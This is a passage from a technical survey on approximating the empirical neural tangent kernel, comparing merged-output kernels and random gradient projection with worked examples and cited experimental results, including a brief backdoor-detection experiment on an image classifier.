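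At initialisation, the rows of W are independent random vectors with mean zero, so w_aᵀMw_b averages to zero for two different outputs. For a single output, w_aᵀMw_a averages to the trace of M divided by n, which is the same for every output. On average, the block is therefore a single number times the identity matrix.

Mohamadi and colleagues then bound how far a particular random network can deviate from this average. They use the Hanson–Wright inequality, which limits how much expressions like w_aᵀMw_b vary when the weights are random. In a fully connected network of width n with ReLU nonlinearities (which replace negative values with zero), the entries differ from their averages by order √n and the diagonal grows in proportion to n, so the relative error is of order 1/√n.

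For a fixed pair of inputs, the main theorem bounds the error from replacing their block with the sum-of-logits value times the identity matrix. The error is measured by the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries, relative to the norm of the true block. With high probability over the initial weights, it is of order n^(−1/2), so quadrupling the width n halves the bound. Two further theorems give the same rate for the relative error in the block's largest eigenvalue and for the difference between the predictions of kernel regression with the two kernels.

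The eigenvalue theorem concerns one O by O block, so it does not directly cover the largest eigenvalue of the kernel over a whole dataset, which is the one of interest here. The Frobenius bound does extend to the full kernel because squared errors add across blocks. If every block has a relative error of at most ε, the full matrix does too. Drawing conclusions about eigenvectors from this bound also requires knowing the spectral gaps.

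Another limit of the merged kernel is that it can recover a mode's pattern over the inputs but not the combination of outputs that goes with it. If every block were exactly a multiple of the identity, each eigenvalue of the N by N kernel would occur O times in the eNTK, and any combination of outputs would work equally well in the corresponding eigenvectors. In a real network, small differences between outputs break these ties, but the merged kernel discards those differences.

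The argument about random rows also applies to the single-logit kernel. If the rows are Gaussian, their sum divided by √O has the same distribution as any one of them, so the two kernels have the same distribution at initialisation. In *More Than a Toy*, Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022) used a single logit for a similar reason when predicting how well a network will generalise. They pointed out that a random last layer makes the expected eNTK one N by N kernel repeated for each output. Mohamadi and colleagues object that this expectation does not show how close any individual network's eNTK is to it. They also suspect that the sum is more sensible than one logit once the weights are no longer random, but they don't prove this.

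### Tests on CIFAR-10 before and after training

To test how well the theorems hold in practice, Mohamadi and colleagues compared the sum-of-logits kernel with the exact eNTK on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. They used a fully connected network of depth 3, a convolutional network of depth 8, ResNet18 and a 16-layer WideResNet, each at several widths and with three random seeds. They trained the networks on the same 1,000 images for 200 epochs and compared the kernels at the start and after every 50 epochs.

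The results at initialisation agreed with the theory. In wider networks, the off-diagonal entries were smaller relative to the diagonal, and the two kernels were closer in Frobenius norm and largest eigenvalue. The smallest eigenvalues mostly followed the same trend, although there is no theorem for them. The exception was the convolutional network, where the eNTK's smallest eigenvalue was close to zero while the merged kernel's stayed above 0.001. The relative difference was therefore very large, as was the difference in condition number (the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest).

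After training, the blocks were no longer close to diagonal, and the two kernels differed more in Frobenius norm and in largest eigenvalue. The gap did not grow steadily, and in some cases it shrank again later in training. These results don't contradict the theorems, which assume random weights, but for the same reason the theorems don't justify using the kernel on a trained network.

Mohamadi and colleagues also used both the merged and the exact kernel for kernel regression, which predicts the outputs on new inputs from their kernel similarity to the training inputs. On 500 test photographs, the difference between the two sets of predictions almost vanished within 50 epochs of training, even as the kernels diverged. The merged kernel also nearly always gave higher test accuracy than the exact one. Mohamadi and colleagues call both results surprising, and suggest that the merged kernel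 may act as a regulariser because it has no interactions between classes to estimate.

The predictions may match simply because the network already fits the training data well. The regression formula starts from the network's own output and adds a correction proportional to the remaining training error, so when that error is small, any two reasonable kernels will give nearly the same prediction. Multiplying the kernel by a constant also doesn't change the predictions of unregularised kernel regression, so matching predictions don't rule out an error in overall scale. Similar predictions are therefore weak evidence that two kernels share their leading eigenmodes.

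Merged kernels can still have informative eigenvectors after training. Lin found the waves of the addition network in single-logit kernels, one for each possible answer. That network had learned its task well, and its weights were far from random.

Even with CIFAR-10's ten classes, the sum-of-logits kernel for the whole dataset takes about 18 gigabytes, a hundredth of the size of the full eNTK. Mohamadi and colleagues also tested the kernel on active learning, where a program repeatedly chooses which examples a person should label next. In a test that started with 100 labelled MNIST digits and added 20 per round, the sum-of-logits kernel led to the same accuracy as the full eNTK in about 15% of the computing time.

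### The trace kernel

Engel, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks*, prefer the trace kernel. They consider it a more precise approximation than the sum of logits because it uses each diagonal entry of the block without assuming that they are all equal. The trace kernel can be pictured as the inner product of two vectors, each formed by joining the O gradients for one input end to end, which gives OP components.

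Dividing each inner product by the norms of the two gradient vectors turns every entry into a cosine between −1 and 1, so each input has a similarity of 1 with itself. This prevents a few inputs with very large gradients from dominating the kernel.

They compared kernels by how well each could reproduce a trained network. For each kernel, they trained a linear classifier whose inputs were an example's similarities to all the training examples. They then used Kendall's τ to compare the probabilities that this surrogate and the network assigned to the correct class of each test example. τ is 1 if the two models rank every pair of test examples in the same order, and 0 if they agree as often as they disagree.

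With the normalised trace kernel, τ was between 0.70 and 0.88 in eight experiments on image and text classifiers. The table below shows the two experiments that compare several kernels, one with ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and the other with the language model BERT-base on judging whether sentences are grammatical. Some kernels use random projections. In the last two columns, the surrogate was trained on the network's outputs instead of the true labels.

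| Kernel | ResNet18, true labels | BERT-base, true labels | ResNet18, network outputs | BERT-base, network outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace, normalised | 0.776 | 0.809 | 0.442 | 0.50 |
| Trace, not normalised | 0.658 | 0.5 | not reported | 0.31 |
| Trace, normalised and projected | 0.737 | 0.800 | 0.444 | 0.50 |
| Sum of logits, normalised and projected | 0.407 | 0.72 | 0.671 | 0.43 |
| Features of the last hidden layer | 0.630 | 0.52 | 0.629 | 0.38 |

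Engel and colleagues did not test the sum-of-logits kernel without projection, so the fair comparison is between the two projected kernels. When they fitted the surrogate to true labels, the trace kernel did much better on ResNet18 and somewhat better on BERT-base. When they fitted it to the network's outputs, the order reversed on ResNet18, where the sum-of-logits kernel had the highest τ of all. The trace kernel's advantage therefore depends on how the surrogate is fitted, which has little to do with how well the kernel approximates the eNTK. The ResNet18 results come from a single trained network.

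The group also got mixed results with a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. They had added a yellow square to a tenth of the training images and changed those images' labels, so that the square would trigger a wrong answer. On clean test images, τ was 0.565 for the projected trace kernel and 0.554 for the projected sum of logits. On test images with the square, it was 0.418 for the trace kernel and 0.665 for the sum of logits. With either kernel, the group could detect the altered test images almost perfectly by checking whether the most similar training images had the square.

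Normalisation is a bigger concern for eigenmodes than these results suggest. It raised τ in every comparison that reports both versions, but it also removes the length of each input's gradient from the kernel. An input whose gradients are ten times as long as another's responds much more strongly to training, which is part of what makes an eigenmode fast. The leading modes of the normalised kernel are therefore not, in general, the patterns that the network learns fastest. The unnormalised trace kernel keeps these lengths. Its trace, and so the sum of its eigenvalues, always equals that of the eNTK. Engel and colleagues note that the sum-of-logits kernel has no such guarantee, and they leave open how closely the trace kernel reproduces the eNTK in other respects.

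The trace kernel also requires much more computation, because it needs O backward passes per input and O times as much work for the inner products. It took 389 GPU-hours for ResNet18 and 1,200 for BERT-base, although the group later judged its layer-by-layer implementation inefficient. Projection reduced these times to 1.12 hours and 22 minutes, respectively, while the projected sum of logits took 7.4 and 12 minutes. Engel and colleagues recommend the projected trace kernel if there are few outputs, but accept that the projected sum of logits may be the only feasible option if there are many.

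### The sum of logits in a softmax classifier

Most classifiers, including language models, turn logits into probabilities with the softmax function. It takes the exponential of each logit and divides by the total, so that the probabilities p add up to 1. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class. Its derivative with respect to the logits is

g = p − y,

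where y has a 1 for the correct class and 0 for all others. Both p and y add up to 1, so the entries of g always add up to zero.

The same fact can be shown without calculus. Adding a constant to every logit multiplies all the exponentials by the same factor, which cancels in the division, so the probabilities and the loss stay the same. The sum-of-logits kernel therefore describes how training on one input would move another input's logits in the direction that raises them all equally, which is the one direction that affects neither its predicted probabilities nor its loss. I deduced this from the formulas, and neither Mohamadi and colleagues nor Engel and colleagues report it.

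The example block has eigenvectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), with eigenvalues 1 and 3 respectively. A two-class softmax classifier depends only on the difference between its logits, so the relevant eigenvalue is 3, but the sum-of-logits kernel returns 1.

More generally, the trace of a block is the sum of its values along any O perpendicular directions. One of these can be the direction in which all logits rise equally, which contributes the sum-of-logits value. What remains is the part that can affect the loss:

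relevant part = trace − sum-of-logits value.

In the example, this is 4 − 1 = 3. Subtracting the sum-of-logits kernel from the trace kernel, before averaging or normalising, therefore gives an N by N kernel of the directions that affect a softmax classifier's predictions.

At initialisation, the rows of the last layer are random and all directions over the outputs behave alike, so the sum of the logits is a good substitute for the other directions even though it doesn't affect the loss. Training removes this symmetry. The gradient of the loss with respect to the row w_c is (p_c − y_c)h, and these gradients sum to zero over the classes. Plain gradient descent, with or without momentum, therefore never changes the sum of the rows, and weight decay only shrinks it.

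In a softmax classifier trained this way, the sum-of-logits kernel therefore combines trained features with a last layer that is still random, so it can reflect only what the earlier layers have learned. This may explain why it works as well as it does. BERT-base in the experiments above had two outputs and a randomly initialised last layer. The two rows of that layer receive exactly opposite gradients, so their sum keeps its random direction even under the Adam-type optimiser that Engel and colleagues used. The projected sum-of-logits kernel still reached a τ of 0.72 there, against 0.80 for the projected trace kernel. With more than two classes, the sum can drift because Adam rescales the gradient of each weight separately.

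Weighting each output by ±1/√O, with random signs that are the same for all inputs, avoids the problem and takes the same amount of computation per pass. The average over many draws of the signs is the trace kernel divided by O. In the example, equal signs give 1 and opposite signs give 3, with an average of 2. A single draw is noisy, but it doesn't systematically pick the direction that has no effect. The single-logit kernel is also less affected by the problem, because only 1/O of its squared weight lies along that direction.

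The objection doesn't apply to networks trained with the squared loss, because their errors need not add up to zero. For softmax models, recent theory is already limited to the directions in which there is an error to correct. *LARK* (2026), a paper on choosing reasoning examples for training language models, writes the gradient of the cross-entropy loss as the Jacobian of the logits times the residual p − y. Its proof therefore needs a condition on the kernel only along these residual directions.

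### Kernels built from loss gradients

Using the residual itself as the weight vector gives the Gram matrix of loss gradients, with entries

gᵢᵀ K(xᵢ, xⱼ) gⱼ.

The entries add up to gᵀKg, which determines the first-order decrease in the total loss. The kernel therefore depends on both how easily the outputs move and how much error is left.

Entries for well-fitted examples in the loss-gradient kernel are therefore close to zero. In the example block, suppose both inputs belong to the first class. If the network gives that class a probability of 0.5 for each input, both residuals are (−0.5, 0.5) and the entry is 1.5. If the probability is 0.99, the residuals are (−0.01, 0.01) and the entry is 0.0006, or 2,500 times smaller. The eNTK block is the same in both cases. If the inputs belonged to different classes, the entry would have the same size but a negative sign.

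The leading eigenvectors of such a kernel concentrate on examples that the network still gets wrong, which late in training may be a handful of difficult or mislabelled ones. This helps identify what drives the next update, but it can hide a pattern that the network has already learned, even if the outputs still change easily along it. The kernel also changes as the errors shrink, even if the eNTK stays fixed.

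An exact relation connects this kernel to one based on logits. The log-odds of the correct class is log(p_y/(1 − p_y)), where p_y is its probability. Its derivative with respect to the logits is y − q, where q contains the probabilities of the wrong classes, rescaled to add up to 1, and a 0 for the correct class. Comparing this with the residual gives

p − y = −(1 − p_y)(y − q).

The gradient of the loss is therefore −(1 − p) times the gradient of the log-odds, where p is the probability of the correct class. Each entry of the loss-gradient kernel is the corresponding entry of the log-odds kernel times (1 − pᵢ)(1 − pⱼ). Removing these factors leaves the log-odds kernel, which uses only directions relevant to the loss but doesn't shrink toward zero as the network fits the data.

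The table compares the kernels on the example block, assuming that both inputs belong to the same class wherever labels matter.

| Kernel | Weights v | Backward passes per input | Value for the example | Needs labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single logit | 1 for one logit, 0 for the rest | 1 | 2 | no |
| Sum of logits | 1/√O for every logit | 1 | 1 | no |
| Trace, averaged | each logit in turn | O | 2 | no |
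| Loss gradient | p − y | 1 | 1.5 at p = 0.5; 0.0006 at p = 0.99 | yes |
| Log-odds | y − q | 1 | 6 | yes |

Engel and colleagues avoid loss-based kernels because they want to explain a classifier's decisions on new data, which has no labels. The log-odds kernel also needs a label, although one could use the class the network predicts. For a language model on ordinary text, the next token serves as the label.

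### Merged kernels of trained language models

The sum-of-logits kernel has been most attractive for models with vocabularies of a hundred thousand tokens or more, where it saves the most. In *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied it to the language models Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B to find general training examples that would help a model in a specialised field with little data, such as medicine or law. Their method scores each general example by its average kernel value with the examples from the field. To save computation, they used a random projection and only the parameters of LoRA, a set of small trainable matrices added to the model.

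Adding the selected examples improved the average score by 8.7 points on Llama3 and 5.1 on Qwen3, while fine-tuning on the specialised data alone improved it by only 0.8 and 0.9. The kernel evidently contains useful information about these models. But the method uses average similarities to a set of examples, so its success doesn't show that the individual eigenmodes are correct.

Wang, Liu and colleagues justify the approximation by splitting the sum-of-logits kernel into the trace kernel, which they treat as exact, and the terms that link different outputs. On 100 examples from a dataset of legal contracts, the gradients of different outputs had a cosine similarity below 0.02. They conclude that the linking terms are small enough to ignore.

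With so many outputs, however, a low similarity for each pair does not guarantee an accurate approximation. With 100,000 outputs whose gradients have equal length, a similarity of 0.02 for every pair would make the linking terms add up to about 2,000 times the trace, and the approximation would be poor. If similarities of that size had random signs, the linking terms would mostly cancel and come to about 2% of the trace, and the approximation would be excellent. Its accuracy therefore depends on the average similarity, including its sign, and not on the typical size. Measuring this average takes little computation, because it only requires comparing the sum-of-logits value with an estimate of the trace from random signs.

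The same group found that the kernel hardly changed direction during fine-tuning. The cosine between the current and initial kernels, flattened into vectors, stayed above 0.99. This supports computing the kernel only once for data selection, but the cosine is a weak test for changes in the eigenmodes beyond the first. In a kernel with two modes whose eigenvalues are 20 and 1, replacing the second mode with a completely different one would still leave a cosine of 0.998.

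One can also keep a few outputs separate and drop the rest. Nikolaou and colleagues did this for a Llama-type model with 3.8 million parameters, using one short story with 256 token positions and only 40 vocabulary entries. The resulting kernel has 10,240 rows, few enough for an exact eigendecomposition, and it showed the same shift towards smaller eigenvalues as their main experiments. The effect was moderate, which they attribute to the small setup. Such a kernel has exact values but contains no information about the omitted tokens.

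Lin's experiment on Gemma-3-270M kept all the outputs, but it gives some indication of what merging them would do. Each eigenvector can be arranged as a table with one row per input and one column per output component. Every eigenvector Lin computed was mostly a single pattern over the inputs multiplied by a single pattern over the outputs. Lin computed them for the kernel of one weight matrix at a time, so the kernel of the whole model may behave differently.

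Suppose a mode with eigenvalue λ has an eigenvector that is exactly such a product, with a pattern u over the inputs and w over the outputs. If the merge uses the same weights v for every input, the mode contributes λ(w·v)²uuᵀ to the merged kernel. The sum-of-logits kernel therefore loses any mode whose output pattern adds up to zero, such as one that raises the logits of nouns and lowers those of verbs by the same total amount. The unaveraged trace kernel keeps every mode at its full eigenvalue λ, but it can blend two modes whose input patterns overlap, because only the full eNTK keeps their output patterns separate.

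This favours the trace kernel over the sum of logits for interpreting a trained language model. Computing the trace kernel directly on Gemma-3-270M would take 262,144 backward passes per input. For all parameters before the last layer, an exact reduction from the vocabulary size to the residual width lowers this to 640.

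## Compressing the gradients by random projection

Merging the outputs leaves one gradient per input, but each gradient still has P components. Random projection shortens each gradient to k numbers, often a few thousand, and computes the kernel from these shorter vectors. Every input and every parameter still contributes, but the projection adds some random error. The required k depends on how the kernel will be used. The usual justification for projection covers individual kernel entries, which need a smaller k than eigenmodes do.

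### The projected kernel and its entries

Choose one scalar per input and let G be the N by P matrix with the per-sample gradients in its rows, so that the Gram matrix is K = GGᵀ. Let S be a k by P matrix of independent random numbers with mean zero and variance 1/k. They can be Gaussian, or simply 1/√k with a random sign. The projected gradient Sg has k components, each a random weighted sum of all P components of g. The projected kernel is

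K̂ = (GSᵀ)(GSᵀ)ᵀ = G SᵀS Gᵀ.

SᵀS averages to the identity over random draws of S, so K̂ is an unbiased estimate of K. All inputs must use the same S, because inner products between gradients with different projections do not approximate the entries of K. For the full eNTK, J replaces G.

For a Gaussian S, the entry for two gradients u and v has variance

(‖u‖²‖v‖² + (u·v)²)/k.

The standard deviation is therefore between 1/√k and √(2/k) times ‖u‖‖v‖, however many parameters the network has. At k = 4,096, these factors are 0.016 and 0.022. The typical error is then about 3.5% of the entry when the gradients have a cosine of 0.5, but nearly as large as the entry when their cosine is 0.02.

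By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a k of order log(n)/ε² is enough to preserve all pairwise distances among n fixed vectors at once, each to within a factor of 1 ± ε. The required k grows only logarithmically with n because the largest of many random errors grows very slowly with their number. For example, 1,024 inputs give about 524,000 pairs, and the largest of that many roughly normal errors is about five standard deviations. At k = 4,096, the worst entry is therefore off by about 0.08 times the product of the two gradient lengths, and doubling the number of inputs would barely change that.

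### The projected kernel as a sample covariance matrix

Small errors in the entries can still add up to a large error in an eigenmode. To see when they do, multiply each row of a Gaussian S by √k, which gives k standard Gaussian vectors a₁, …, a_k in parameter space, and let z_j = Ga_j. Then

K̂ = (1/k) Σ z_j z_jᵀ.

Each z_j is the first-order change in the N scalars when all parameters move by independent random amounts. It is a Gaussian vector with mean zero and covariance GGᵀ = K, so the projected kernel is the sample covariance matrix of k such vectors. Finding the eigenmodes of K from it is the same problem as principal component analysis of N variables with only k observations.

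K̂ therefore has at most k nonzero eigenvalues. On average, their sum is correct but the largest is too high. The top eigenvalue of K̂ is the maximum of wᵀK̂w over all vectors w of length 1. The true top eigenvector gives λ₁ on average, and the maximum can only be higher, because the maximizing w also fits the random errors in K̂.

The size of this inflation is easiest to see by reversing the order of the factors again. The k by k matrix SGᵀGSᵀ has the same nonzero eigenvalues as K̂. Each mode of K has a corresponding unit direction vᵢ in parameter space, so with sᵢ = Svᵢ,

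SGᵀGSᵀ = Σ λᵢ sᵢsᵢᵀ.

Every sᵢ is a random vector of length about 1. A few random vectors in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the leading modes remain nearly perpendicular after projection. A kernel on a large dataset may have many more than k small modes, which cannot all be perpendicular in k dimensions. These spread over all directions, and their contributions add up to roughly (T/k) times the identity, where T is the sum of their eigenvalues.

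This adds about T/k to every eigenvalue, so a leading eigenvalue λ is estimated as about λ + T/k. The corresponding estimated eigenvector also mixes in some of the small modes, so only a fraction λ/(λ + T/k) of its squared length lies along the true eigenvector. A mode with an eigenvalue far below T/k cannot be distinguished from the noise.

Suppose a kernel on 10,000 inputs has leading eigenvalues 100, 10 and 1, and all the others are 0.05. The small eigenvalues then sum to T ≈ 500, and projecting to k = 1,000 dimensions puts the floor at about 0.5.

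| True eigenvalue | Approximate eigenvalue after projection | Share of the estimated eigenvector along the true one |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100.5 | 99.5% |
| 10 | 10.5 | 95% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 67% |
| 0.05 (9,997 modes) | around 0.5 for 997 modes, 0 for the other 9,000 | close to none |

Since T is at most tr(K), the ratio tr(K)/k is a quick, cautious estimate of the floor. The true floor can be much lower if the first mode accounts for most of the trace, as it did for the MNIST digits used by Jacot and colleagues. The calculation also assumes that the leading eigenvalues are well separated, since projection can mix two modes with nearly equal eigenvalues even if both are far above the floor.

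If N is smaller than k, no flat floor forms, because there are too few small modes to fill the space, but the eigenvalues still spread out. According to random matrix theory, when N is large and k = 4N, every eigenvalue of K̂ lies between about 0.25 and 2.25 times the true one. Well-separated leading eigenvalues are much more accurate, with a relative standard deviation of about √(2/k), or 2.2% at k = 4,096.

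A measurement on a related matrix agrees with this formula. In *Spectral Edge Dynamics of Training Trajectories*, Xu (2026) studied the Gram matrix of ten successive parameter changes between checkpoints of a small language model trained on simple stories. Projection affects this matrix in the same way as a Gram matrix of per-sample gradients. Xu compared the ratio of the second to the third singular value before and after projection. The singular values are the square roots of the Gram matrix's eigenvalues, so if each eigenvalue has a relative standard deviation of √(2/k) and the errors are independent, the ratio should be off by about 0.8/√k on average.

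| k | Mean error Xu measured | Largest error Xu measured | Mean error expected from 0.8/√k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9.6% | 22.4% | 11.3% |
| 100 | 7.4% | 20.2% | 8.0% |
| 200 | 5.4% | 17.0% | 5.7% |
| 500 | 3.0% | 10.5% | 3.6% |
| 1,000 | 2.5% | 6.4% | 2.5% |

Xu concludes that k = 10N is enough even for models with billions of parameters. Xu is right that the number of parameters doesn't matter, but a mean error of 7.4% may be too large for other purposes. The test also used only ten rows, so it cannot show what happens to small modes when N is larger than k.

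### Preserving an inverse

Much of the interest in projected gradients comes from influence functions, which estimate how giving a training example more weight would change the loss on a test example. The estimate is gᵀF⁻¹g′, where g and g′ are the gradients for the two examples and F is a P by P matrix that approximates the curvature of the loss. A common choice is F = GᵀG/N, which has the same nonzero eigenvalues as K/N. Users often add a small constant, called a ridge, to every eigenvalue of F before inverting it.

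Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions*, object that the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which people use to justify projection here, covers distances but not inverses. An inverse depends most on the smallest eigenvalues, which projection distorts most. They prove that, without a ridge, projection preserves the influence between all gradients in the range of F if and only if S maps no nonzero vector in that range to zero. This requires k to be at least the rank of F, which is usually about N for a network with more parameters than training examples. If k is smaller, no bound on the relative error can hold for all gradients.

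A ridge reduces the required k. Let ρ be the ridge on the scale of the kernel's eigenvalues, which is N times the ridge on F. Hu and colleagues show that k then has to grow with the effective dimension,

d(ρ) = Σ λᵢ/(λᵢ + ρ),

which counts modes well above ρ as about 1 each and modes well below it as almost 0. In the example with 10,000 inputs, d is about 51 for ρ = 10 and 479 for ρ = 1. A k of order d(ρ)/ε² is enough, and for Gaussian projections they also construct cases where a smaller order fails.

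The proof compares S'S-weighted and unweighted versions of the same matrix. In terms of the kernel, it bounds the difference between K(K + ρI)⁻¹ and K̂(K̂ + ρI)⁻¹ by ε in every direction. This works because adding ρ to a tiny eigenvalue gives almost ρ, whether or not the projection has distorted that eigenvalue. A subspace embedding, the older kind of guarantee, requires wᵀK̂w to be within a factor of 1 ± ε of wᵀKw for every w, so it must preserve the tiny eigenvalues too and needs k of order rank(K)/ε².

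An accurate regularised inverse is weak evidence for accurate eigenmodes. With ρ = 1, eigenvalues of 100 and 50 in K become 0.990 and 0.980 in K(K + ρI)⁻¹. Swapping the two eigenvectors would change the latter matrix by only 0.01, well within a tolerance of ε = 0.1.

| What has to be accurate | Order of k required |
|---|---|
| Every entry, to within ε times the gradient lengths | log(N)/ε² |
| A well-separated mode λ, with a share 1 − ε of its eigenvector correct | T/(ελ) |
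| The inverse with ridge ρ | d(ρ)/ε² |
| wᵀKw for every w, to a relative error ε | rank(K)/ε² |
| The inverse without a ridge | rank(K) |

Hu and colleagues tested the theory on three small classifiers, the largest a 9-layer residual network, with 5,000 training examples each. The eigenvalues fell quickly, so d(ρ) was far below 5,000 for moderate ridges. The error began to shrink once k reached the order of d(ρ), and a k of 10 to 100 times d(ρ) brought a standard data-attribution score close to its best value. A large ridge suppresses both projection errors and useful curvature, so the ridge with the smallest projection error was not the most useful. They recommend first choosing the ridge on validation data with a large k, then finding the smallest k that works.

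Projection causes an additional error on new inputs. If a test gradient has a part perpendicular to all training gradients, that part does not affect the exact result, but projection makes it overlap slightly with the training gradients. Hu and colleagues' bound on this leakage again requires k to be of the order of the rank, even with a ridge. In their experiments, however, the leakage fell quickly as k grew.

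### Making the projection affordable

For Gemma-3-270M and k = 4,096, the matrix S would take up 4.4 terabytes, four times as much as the gradients it compresses. A program can avoid storing S by generating each block of random signs from a seed when needed, and regenerating the same block for the next batch of inputs.

Projecting N gradients of length P down to k dimensions with a dense matrix S takes NkP multiplications, while computing the exact Gram matrix takes N²P, or about half that if symmetry is used. Dense projection therefore saves arithmetic only if k is well below N. For 1,024 inputs and k = 4,096, it takes at least four times as many multiplications as computing the exact kernel.

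Sparse projections require less computation because each column of S has only a few nonzero entries, so each gradient component affects only a few of the k outputs. Hu and colleagues used this type in their experiments. However, two unusually large components may contribute to the same output and distort it.

Another option is the subsampled randomised Hadamard transform. It flips the sign of each gradient component at random, mixes all components with a fixed pattern of additions and subtractions, then randomly selects k of the results and rescales them. The mixing takes about P log₂P operations per gradient, or roughly 10¹³ for the Gemma example, compared with 10¹⁵ for a dense projection.

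Mukherjee, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Approximation for Interpretable Representer Landmarks*, derived the exact variance of an entry under this transform:

(P − k)/((P − 1)k) × (‖u‖²‖v‖² + (u·v)² − 2Σuᵢ²vᵢ²).

The first factor is zero at k = P, where the transform is a rotation and loses nothing. The last term lowers the variance when a few parameters dominate both gradients. In tests with P = 256 and k = 32, the formula matched the measured variance to within 4%, while the Johnson–Lindenstrauss rate was up to 2.5 times too high. The improvement should be smaller for large networks. At Gemma's size the factor (P − k)/(P − 1) is 0.99998, so only the correction for dominant parameters can noticeably lower the variance.

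Mukherjee and colleagues also calculated how the projection error combines with the error from merging the outputs. They weight the outputs by random Gaussian numbers, similar to the random signs discussed above, and average over h draws. With one draw and ten outputs whose block is a multiple of the identity, the merged entry has a relative standard deviation of 45%. The error from projecting to a few thousand dimensions is much smaller, so adding draws would reduce the total error far more than increasing k. Random signs would have no merging error in this case, because their squares are all equal. If all draws share the same S, part of the projection error does not shrink as draws are added.

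### Projecting a layer's inputs and output derivatives separately

The gradient of a dense layer is a sum over tokens of multiplication tables δhᵀ, where h is the layer's input and δ holds the output derivatives. One can therefore project the two vectors with separate small matrices and multiply the results:

S_δ(Σ_t δ_t h_tᵀ)S_hᵀ = Σ_t (S_δδ_t)(S_h h_t)ᵀ.

The program never forms the full gradient. For a layer with 640 inputs and 640 outputs, it projects the input and the gradient at the output to 64 numbers each, which gives 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers for the layer. A passage of 64 tokens then takes about 5.5 million multiplications, compared with 1.7 billion for a dense projection of the same gradient to the same size. LoGra (Choe et al., 2024) uses this factorised projection for influence functions, and GraSS (2025) belongs to the same family.

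The saving comes with a larger error. For one token, the squared length of the projected gradient is the product of two estimates, each based on 64 numbers. Its relative standard deviation is about 25%, compared with 2.2% for an ordinary Gaussian projection to 4,096 numbers. The error is smaller for passages whose tokens have varied gradients, and it partly averages out over layers with independent projections. If 100 layers contributed equally, the relative error of their sum would be about 2.5%, but each input would need 409,600 numbers.

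Hu and colleagues reach the same conclusion for the regularised inverse. Under their bounds, the total k needed for an error of ε grows as 1/ε⁴ instead of 1/ε², because each of the two small projections must be accurate by itself. They argue that this is due to the factorised form, not a weakness in their proof. The trade-off may be worthwhile for roughly ranking similar examples, but a kernel meant for eigenmodes needs more care.

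### Storage for Gemma-3-270M

At k = 4,096 and four bytes per number, projection has the following effect on the 1,024 passages from Lin's experiment.

| Gradients kept for each input | Full size | Projected size |
|---|---|---|
| One scalar | 1.1 terabytes | 17 megabytes |
| All 640 residual components | 710 terabytes | 11 gigabytes |
| All 262,144 logits | 290 petabytes | 4.4 terabytes |

There is little reason to project in the single-scalar case, since a program can compute the small exact kernel one layer at a time. With 100,000 passages, however, the gradients would take 108 terabytes, and their projections only 1.6 gigabytes.

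With several outputs per input, the projected kernel would still be too large to store, but the k by k matrix SJᵀJSᵀ has the same nonzero eigenvalues and takes up 67 megabytes. A program can compute this matrix by adding up the contributions of the inputs one at a time. Multiplying each of the matrix's eigenvectors by JSᵀ and rescaling gives the corresponding eigenvector of the projected kernel.

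Projection also changes which kind of differentiation takes less computation. Each column of JSᵀ is J times a random direction in parameter space, and a single JVP computes it for all outputs together. Covering every logit of one passage therefore takes 4,096 JVPs instead of 262,144 VJPs. This makes it conceivable to approximate the full eNTK of a small language model without merging its outputs. The approximation's noise floor would depend on the sum of the small eigenvalues across all 268 million combinations of input and output, and nobody has reported that sum.

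### Results on trained networks

Park and colleagues introduced TRAK, a data-attribution method that made random projection popular for large networks, in 2023. TRAK projects gradients of a loss-based quantity, and Hu and colleagues list it among methods that invert without a ridge. They note that increasing the projection dimension k did not always improve the results in some of Park and colleagues' experiments, and that later work traced this kind of behaviour to the interaction between k and the ridge.

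Engel and colleagues adapted TRAK's software to logit gradients to compute their projected trace and sum-of-logits kernels, and used k = 10,240 in every experiment. For a single pair of gradients, a projection of this size should change the cosine by no more than about 0.01 on average. Engel and colleagues found that large differences between the projected and unprojected trace kernels were exponentially rare, and concluded that projection was well justified.

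Their own test with altered CIFAR-10 images was less favourable. When they projected the trace kernel, Kendall's τ between the kernel-based classifier and the network fell from 0.643 to 0.565 on clean images and from 0.569 to 0.418 on images with the yellow square. Detection of the altered images barely worsened, plausibly because it used only the five most similar training images, which depend on the largest entries, while the classifier could also use small eigenmodes. These figures come from a single network, so random variation in fitting the classifier may also have contributed.

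Projection made the trace kernel of ResNet18 almost 350 times faster to compute in these experiments. The speedup should have been only about a factor of 5 with 50,000 training images and k = 10,240, according to Engel and colleagues' operation counts. Most of the difference must therefore come from their inefficient implementation of the unprojected kernel.

Older sketching methods for neural tangent kernels, by Zandieh and colleagues and by Han and colleagues in 2021, approximate the infinite-width kernel, so they cannot replace random projection of the gradients for a trained network.

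### Random combinations of the data

*Convergence and Sketching-Based Efficient Computation of Neural Tangent Kernel Weights* (Hirsch and Pichi, 2025) applies randomness to the data instead of the parameters. It deals with physics-informed networks, which learn to solve a differential equation by reducing its error at sample points. The kernel helps balance the parts of the loss and must be updated often as the network trains.

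Their estimator draws a Gaussian vector g with one number per data point, moves the parameters a small distance Δt along Jᵀg, and measures how the outputs change. Dividing the change by Δt gives approximately JJᵀg = Kg, without forward-mode differentiation. Since ggᵀ is the identity on average, the matrix

½(Kggᵀ + ggᵀK)

is an unbiased estimate of K, apart from an error proportional to Δt. Averaging the estimates from successive training steps reduces the noise, and the whole procedure makes training take about 2.5 times as long.

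A single estimate has rank at most 2 and usually one negative eigenvalue, so many samples are needed to get meaningful eigenmodes. Hirsch and Pichi tested the method on a regression problem with 50 data points and three parameters. With 2,000 samples the estimated kernel still had visible artefacts, and with 20,000 it matched the exact one well. Yet 50 kernel-vector products, one for each data point, would have recovered every column of the matrix up to the error from Δt. The method is better suited to estimating the traces of parts of the kernel, which is their main use for it. On a wave equation with 900 sample points, the resulting loss weights were close to the exact ones, although the largest was too low and the smallest too high.

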